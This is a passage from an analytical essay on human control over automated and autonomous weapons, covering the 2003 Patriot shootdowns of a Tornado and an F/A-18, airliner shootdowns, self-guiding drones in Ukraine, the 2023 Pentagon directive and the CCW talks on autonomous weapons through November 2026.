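- Situational understanding: they know enough about what is going on around them.
- Scrutiny: they are able to question the system's choice of target, for instance against other sources, and do not simply trust it.

The first two conditions are close to the primer's requirement that operators know enough about the weapon, the target and the context. The scrutiny condition goes further, since a well-briefed crew may still have no means of checking what the screen shows. But the main disagreement is about whether crews of automatic defences meet such conditions in practice. Horowitz and Scharre assumed that they do, while Bode and Watts thought that in several documented cases they had not.

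### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The best-documented of these cases involve Patriot in the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Late on 22 March (GMT), a British Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

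Almost none of the information the crew could have checked was available. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own. The crew's equipment could send the encrypted query but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.

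The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types found around the world, and a Tornado descending towards Kuwait met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed.

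The American investigators judged the crew less harshly, finding that it had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

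After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

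The interceptor's own seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found none, and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, as The Register (2004) reported, and died at once. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement after launch, though the board judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight. The case also complicates the argument over ICRAC's abort condition, since the pilot died even though there was a means of calling off the attack.

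The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found three wider failings. The identification equipment worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share information well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

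The Army Research Laboratory reached a harsher verdict on the organisation. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the laboratory's work on the question, reported that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had refused to face how much supervising a system differs from controlling it. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies he worked on had found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the first guidance to units told them not to use it. The mode came from Safeguard, which was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on the automatic mode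 and cut crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper.

### Patriot and the three components

The primer's three components are easy to apply to these shootdowns.

The cases differ in whether anyone decided to fire. In the Tornado case, the crew consciously chose to fire, but the choice was hardly an informed one. They resemble the person with the light bulb more than the fighter pilot, because they had almost nothing to check the symbol on the screen against. In the F/A-18 case, nobody decided to fire. The order to ready the launchers could count as the relevant decision, as switching on the automatic mode does for a ship's gun, but the officer who gave the order did not realise what it would do.

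The information component requires operators to know enough to ensure that their action is lawful. This leaves a loophole, because an honest mistake in self-defence may well be lawful. The American finding that the crew followed its rules of engagement when it shot down the Tornado supports this reading. But "ensure" sets a high standard, and a crew that could not tell a friendly jet from an enemy missile could not meet it. The F/A-18 case fails the requirement more clearly, because the officer lacked basic knowledge of the state of his own weapon.

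The official inquiries found that design and training failed in both cases. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that much of this failure began years before the war. He says the armed forces usually let operators try out software only when it is too late and too expensive to change. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could alter the settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

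So the Army's use of Patriot in 2003 does not meet the 2015 definition, if the definition is taken seriously. This counts in favour of the definition and against deriving it from accepted practice. A defender could answer that the baseline is Patriot operated by a well-trained crew with good communications links. That is reasonable, but the baseline then includes only good practice, and someone must have a standard for good practice before looking at the weapons.

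### What the failures can show

Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone terribly wrong. Such cases can reveal how control breaks down, but not how often. For Patriot in 2003 some figures exist. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, eight of them clear successes and the ninth a probable one, along with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives two very different rates:

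Wrong engagements: 2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18 per cent.

Friendly aircraft shot down per flight: 2 ÷ 41,000, or one in 20,500.

The Army called the 18 per cent unacceptable, while the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. When Patriot fired, it was wrong nearly one time in five, but a pilot's risk on any given flight was small. Neither figure measures how much control the crews had, and a low accident rate might result more from light air traffic than from good supervision. There are no comparable figures for the other systems in the catalogue.

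Automation also played different parts in the three airliner cases. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, fitted with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis showed the correct altitude and showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards them. Aegis did add to the confusion by automatically giving the airliner a new track number while the old one passed to a Navy aircraft. Still, people identified the target and decided to fire. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the *Sides*, had the same radar data and did not fire. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a comparison, but it is a loose one because the two ships had different captains and the *Vincennes*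 was in a gunfight.

Much less is known about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle appears to have operated without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it, and so without information on civilian air traffic. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the level of human control remains uncertain. A crew with a simple manual weapon and no access to flight data might have made the same mistake.

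In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq hours before and expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to decide, and tried but failed to reach his superiors for permission. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misidentified it. If so, the system might not have fired in automatic mode, at least if the software was set to detect only cruise missiles.

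Operators in these cases lacked time and outside information far more consistently than they placed too much trust in a machine. Bode and Watts regard the incidents as representative of others, including the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down, so it is poor evidence about automated air defences. Their claim that automation has made human control meaningless is well supported for Patriot but only partly supported for the rest.

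### Replies from Hawley and Scharre

Scharre addressed this record in a 2016 paper, which Bode and Watts quote. He wrote that Patriot's complexity had led its operators to misunderstand what it was doing, and that the risk of failure in such systems "can be reduced but never entirely eliminated". A year later, CNAS published Hawley's account in the same series as the primer, with a preface by Scharre, who attributed the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures and wanted the armed forces to learn from them. This is a more cautious use of existing weapons than the primer's because it treats their record as a source of warnings as well as precedents.

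Hawley made many of the same points before Bode and Watts did. He thinks people are very poor at supervising automation, and he reports that the official requirement of "positive human control" could amount to little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice. Yet he does not oppose such systems, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack. He asks instead for prudent use, with crews who accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it, long training on hard cases, and a development process that takes users' views into account.

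Davidovic sees no good safety argument for having a person approve a weapon's targets if the weapon works more safely without one. She also notes that engineers test these weapons together with their operators, and adjust the display until the operators reliably accept the machine's correct answers. After enough adjustment, an operator's agreement is little evidence of his own judgement. On Aegis, she finds human judgement mainly in the commander's advance choice of how much freedom to give the system against each kind of threat. Bode and Watts put the decisive moment later, when somebody uses the weapon on a particular target. On the *Vincennes*, the person deciding at that moment decided wrongly, but in the F/A-18 case a person who understood the mode could have prevented the launch.

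The Army did change its practice after 2003. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the system from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval. Instructors began to teach crews to query the system's classifications. However, training hardly got longer, and crew members still moved on to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of later software, incidents like those of 2003 continued, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

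## New weapons and the UN negotiations, 2016 to November 2026

A standard based on accepted weapons depends on which weapons armed forces have at the time. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz believed that only one loitering munition in service, the Harpy, chose its own targets. Researchers soon drew up longer lists, and by 2025 both sides in Ukraine were flying drones that steered themselves through the last part of an attack.

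### Inventories of weapons in service

In 2016 Heather Roff published a dataset of the autonomous functions of existing weapons. She recorded which tasks each weapon could perform without a person, such as homing, navigating or identifying a target, rather than classifying the weapon as autonomous or not. This avoids Gubrud's dispute with Scharre and Horowitz over labels. It also shows how much ordinary missiles have in common with the weapons that campaigners feared.

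In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a survey by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen. They collected open-source information on 381 military systems with some autonomous function, many of them unarmed, and found that 89 states had automatic air defences. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30. The number of owners can hardly have tripled in that time, so most of the difference is probably because Boulanin and Verbruggen counted a wider range of systems.

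In 2023 Bode and Watts turned from air defences to loitering munitions and catalogued 24 types. Manufacturers usually said that an operator approves each strike, but Bode and Watts thought that many of the weapons could find and attack a target without an operator if their users allowed it. The 24 types therefore cannot all be counted as successors to the Harpy. The catalogue shows how common the airframe and sensors had become, but manufacturers' brochures do not show how crews use the weapons.

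### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had done so. The manufacturer said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. No outside party has established what the operators in Libya decided.

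The self-guiding drones in Ukraine are easier to classify. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, usually over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

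In such an attack, the drone pilot sees the individual target while choosing it. That is more than a fighter pilot does when firing a missile that locks on after launch, so the drone fits comfortably among the weapons that Horowitz and Scharre accepted. It is less clear how often the software drifts to a neighbouring object, or whether the drone pilot can still call off the attack once the link is lost.

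In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian drone, used AI to search for and select targets by itself. If so, the people who launch it choose an area and perhaps a type of target, as a Harpy crew does. But a Harpy looks for radar signals, and few civilian objects emit similar ones, while a drone that relies on a camera has to distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's. The account comes from Russia's enemy, and it leaves open how well the drone recognises targets and how often Russian units let it choose them.

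These weapons are a problem for the baseline argument because, as they spread, the standard can loosen without anyone amending it. Suppose diplomats had agreed in 2015 that control is meaningful if it matches the control people have over weapons currently in use. The Harpy would have been a rare exception. Ten years later, a government could apply the same words, point to drones that search for targets in several armies, and call them normal practice.

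Horowitz and Scharre partly guarded against a shifting baseline by counting only weapons that armed forces use without controversy, and the Kargu-2 caused considerable controversy. Still, no one is responsible for deciding when a weapon has become uncontroversial, and a weapon that many armies own will have many defenders. Negotiators could keep the baseline from shifting by tying it to a date, such as March 2015, or to a list of permitted classes like the one Gubrud proposed. A date would also admit every bad practice in use on that day, whereas a list would require someone to defend each entry.

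### The American directive of 2023

In 2023 the Pentagon shifted its baseline for human control by changing a few words in its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version had exempted automatic defences from senior review only if they protected installations and vehicles with people in them. The revision extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Operators must still supervise these systems, and the systems still may not select people as targets. But on an uncrewed boat, supervision depends on the radio link, and nobody is on board to disable the gun by hand, a safeguard that Scharre and Horowitz had valued.

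Otherwise the Pentagon changed little. The directive still covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and it still treats a missile as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its target. A new working group helps officials through the senior review, and Scharre said this put the "bureaucratic machinery" for the process in place. The definitions now use "operator" instead of "human operator". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) considers this harmless, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

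### Homing missiles in the UN definition

In Geneva in November 2023, the CCW's members gave their group of governmental experts the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let governments write rules without agreeing whether the rules would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks.

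The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered any functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if an operator had set the parameters of the target. Read literally, this definition included the Harpy, as well as the AMRAAM and every other missile that finds its target after launch. The draft made no exception for accepted weapons and only mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future.

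By the end of August 2026, the draft definition had a second sentence that excluded systems where people had determined the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, Germany noted concerns that "the exclusion of systems like fire-and-forget" could make the definition too narrow. Ireland saw the exception as a loophole, and its delegate argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil wanted the sentence to refer to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Nigeria and New Zealand were among those that welcomed the idea.

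The delegates also argued over word order. Bangladesh feared that a "specific group of targets" could mean a broad category from which the machine chooses, and preferred a "group of specific targets", where a person has determined each one. Panama, Colombia and the Red Cross wanted the same change. South Korea thought a common understanding of the phrase would be enough.

In den Bosch kept his wording and put an interpretation on the record on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a system falls outside the definition only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, for example "a particular formation". If they only named a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system stays within the definition.

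This is almost the same line that the companion paper drew between HARM and Harpy. It also resembles the "specific target groups" of the American directive, whose first version Scharre had helped to draft. In den Bosch credited neither the directive nor the primer when he explained the phrase, so the similarity does not prove that it came from either. In the companion paper, Scharre and Horowitz had defined an autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do. But the group considered proposals based on a system's purpose and did not adopt them, and In den Bosch stressed that the definition depends on what a system is capable of.

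The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The final definition covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". How it applies to the weapons of 2015 is a matter of inference:

- An AMRAAM or a HARM falls outside it when the crew has chosen the aircraft or radar.
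- A sensor fuzed weapon falls outside it when the pilot has seen the group of tanks.
- A Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile probably falls outside it when the crew has identified an enemy formation, even if the missile picks the ship.
- A Harpy falls inside it, because its crew has named only a class of radar in an area.
- Phalanx in automatic mode probably falls inside it too, because it can shoot down an aircraft with people on board and nobody selects the individual target.

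A weapon that meets the definition is subject to the rules on control, but is not illegal for that reason alone. The anti-ship missile is the difficult case, because Ireland's objection fully applies to it if the crew's information is old, and In den Bosch set no limit on how old that information can be.

The final version replaced "functionally integrated" with components "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one part may find a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and the parts may swap roles during a battle. Nobody could then list in advance which combinations count as an autonomous weapon. The baseline argument has a similar weakness because it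 compares weapons one at a time. A missile that everyone accepts when a pilot picks its target may belong to a very different system when software proposes the target.

### Human judgement and control

The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft. That draft instead states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This is close to the compliance view that Horowitz and Scharre's definition had favoured, since the law itself sets how much control is enough. The draft suggests several ways for states to ensure it:

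- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the system in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
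- The system operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Other paragraphs call for realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces that people can understand, much as the primer's design and training component does. But Article 36 had also asked for the draft's limits on time and area, which the primer's definition left out. The draft also brings back a weak form of ICRAC's abort condition. A missile that runs out of fuel within minutes might meet it without any radio link, if falling into the sea counts as disabling itself.

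Governments gave up some of this in 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted these weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers for one day, and a weapon that strikes it the next day hits a civilian object. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use a target profile representing people.

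Both limits would have matched 2015 practice fairly well, except perhaps for the South Korean sentry robot. Diplomats thus used existing practice more readily to permit weapons than to forbid them. They made room for existing homing missiles in the definition, but by July they had dropped one limit that existing weapons mostly observe and had not included the other.

Not everyone thinks new prohibitions are needed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians limits where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people rests on more than that duty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not also endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that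 police forces and criminals would acquire them.

On 3 September, in the last week of talks, In den Bosch also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum.

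When presenting the final report, In den Bosch spoke of a requirement of "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". Türkiye used the same phrase when it recorded its reservations. It understood the requirement as adding no legal standard to the existing laws of war, which would give maximalists nothing new. In its view, the requirement also did not demand "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Horowitz and Scharre could have agreed with this second point, since no one directs a torpedo after launch.

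### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group of experts could only make recommendations, so it asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus what should happen next. Most of the open disagreement was about whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to do so (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the treaty's 128. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument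 on autonomous weapons*. That total is larger partly because a state can want a binding treaty without endorsing the rolling text. Neither level of support was enough to open negotiations, because the CCW decides by consensus.

Positions were already far apart in September, as the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. Austria said that the outcome fell well below its expectations, after a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it wanted negotiations based on the text to begin at once. It thought another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar position, calling the text incomplete but sufficient.

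Russia welcomed the report and wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and expected these weapons to have humanitarian advantages. Russia agreed that human control was important for compliance with the law, but thought each state should decide what form it takes. A government could then declare almost any practice of its own to be adequate control. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all, and Britain asked for one with broad support. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

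On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, circulated a compromise. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen in 2028, ending in a "draft protocol", the CCW's form for binding rules. Seven countries from different regions had wanted to finish a year earlier, with 25 days of talks. On 29 October, 163 states voted in New York for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but it cannot bind the CCW conference in Geneva, which works by consensus.

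The conference opened on 16 November and reached a decision at its end, late on the 20th or on the 21st (accounts differ). It did not give the expert group a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a failure Ziegler stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the group will instead keep drafting a text of rules until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the text should be legally binding. AFP was more hopeful about the same decision in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), but noted that while most states favoured a binding agreement, countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

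So far, this supports the political half of the baseline argument, since the experts reached consensus on a definition that does not cover ordinary homing missiles. But that concession did not persuade the reluctant states to negotiate a treaty, and the decision did not end the dispute over weapons that target people. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific ban on these weapons.
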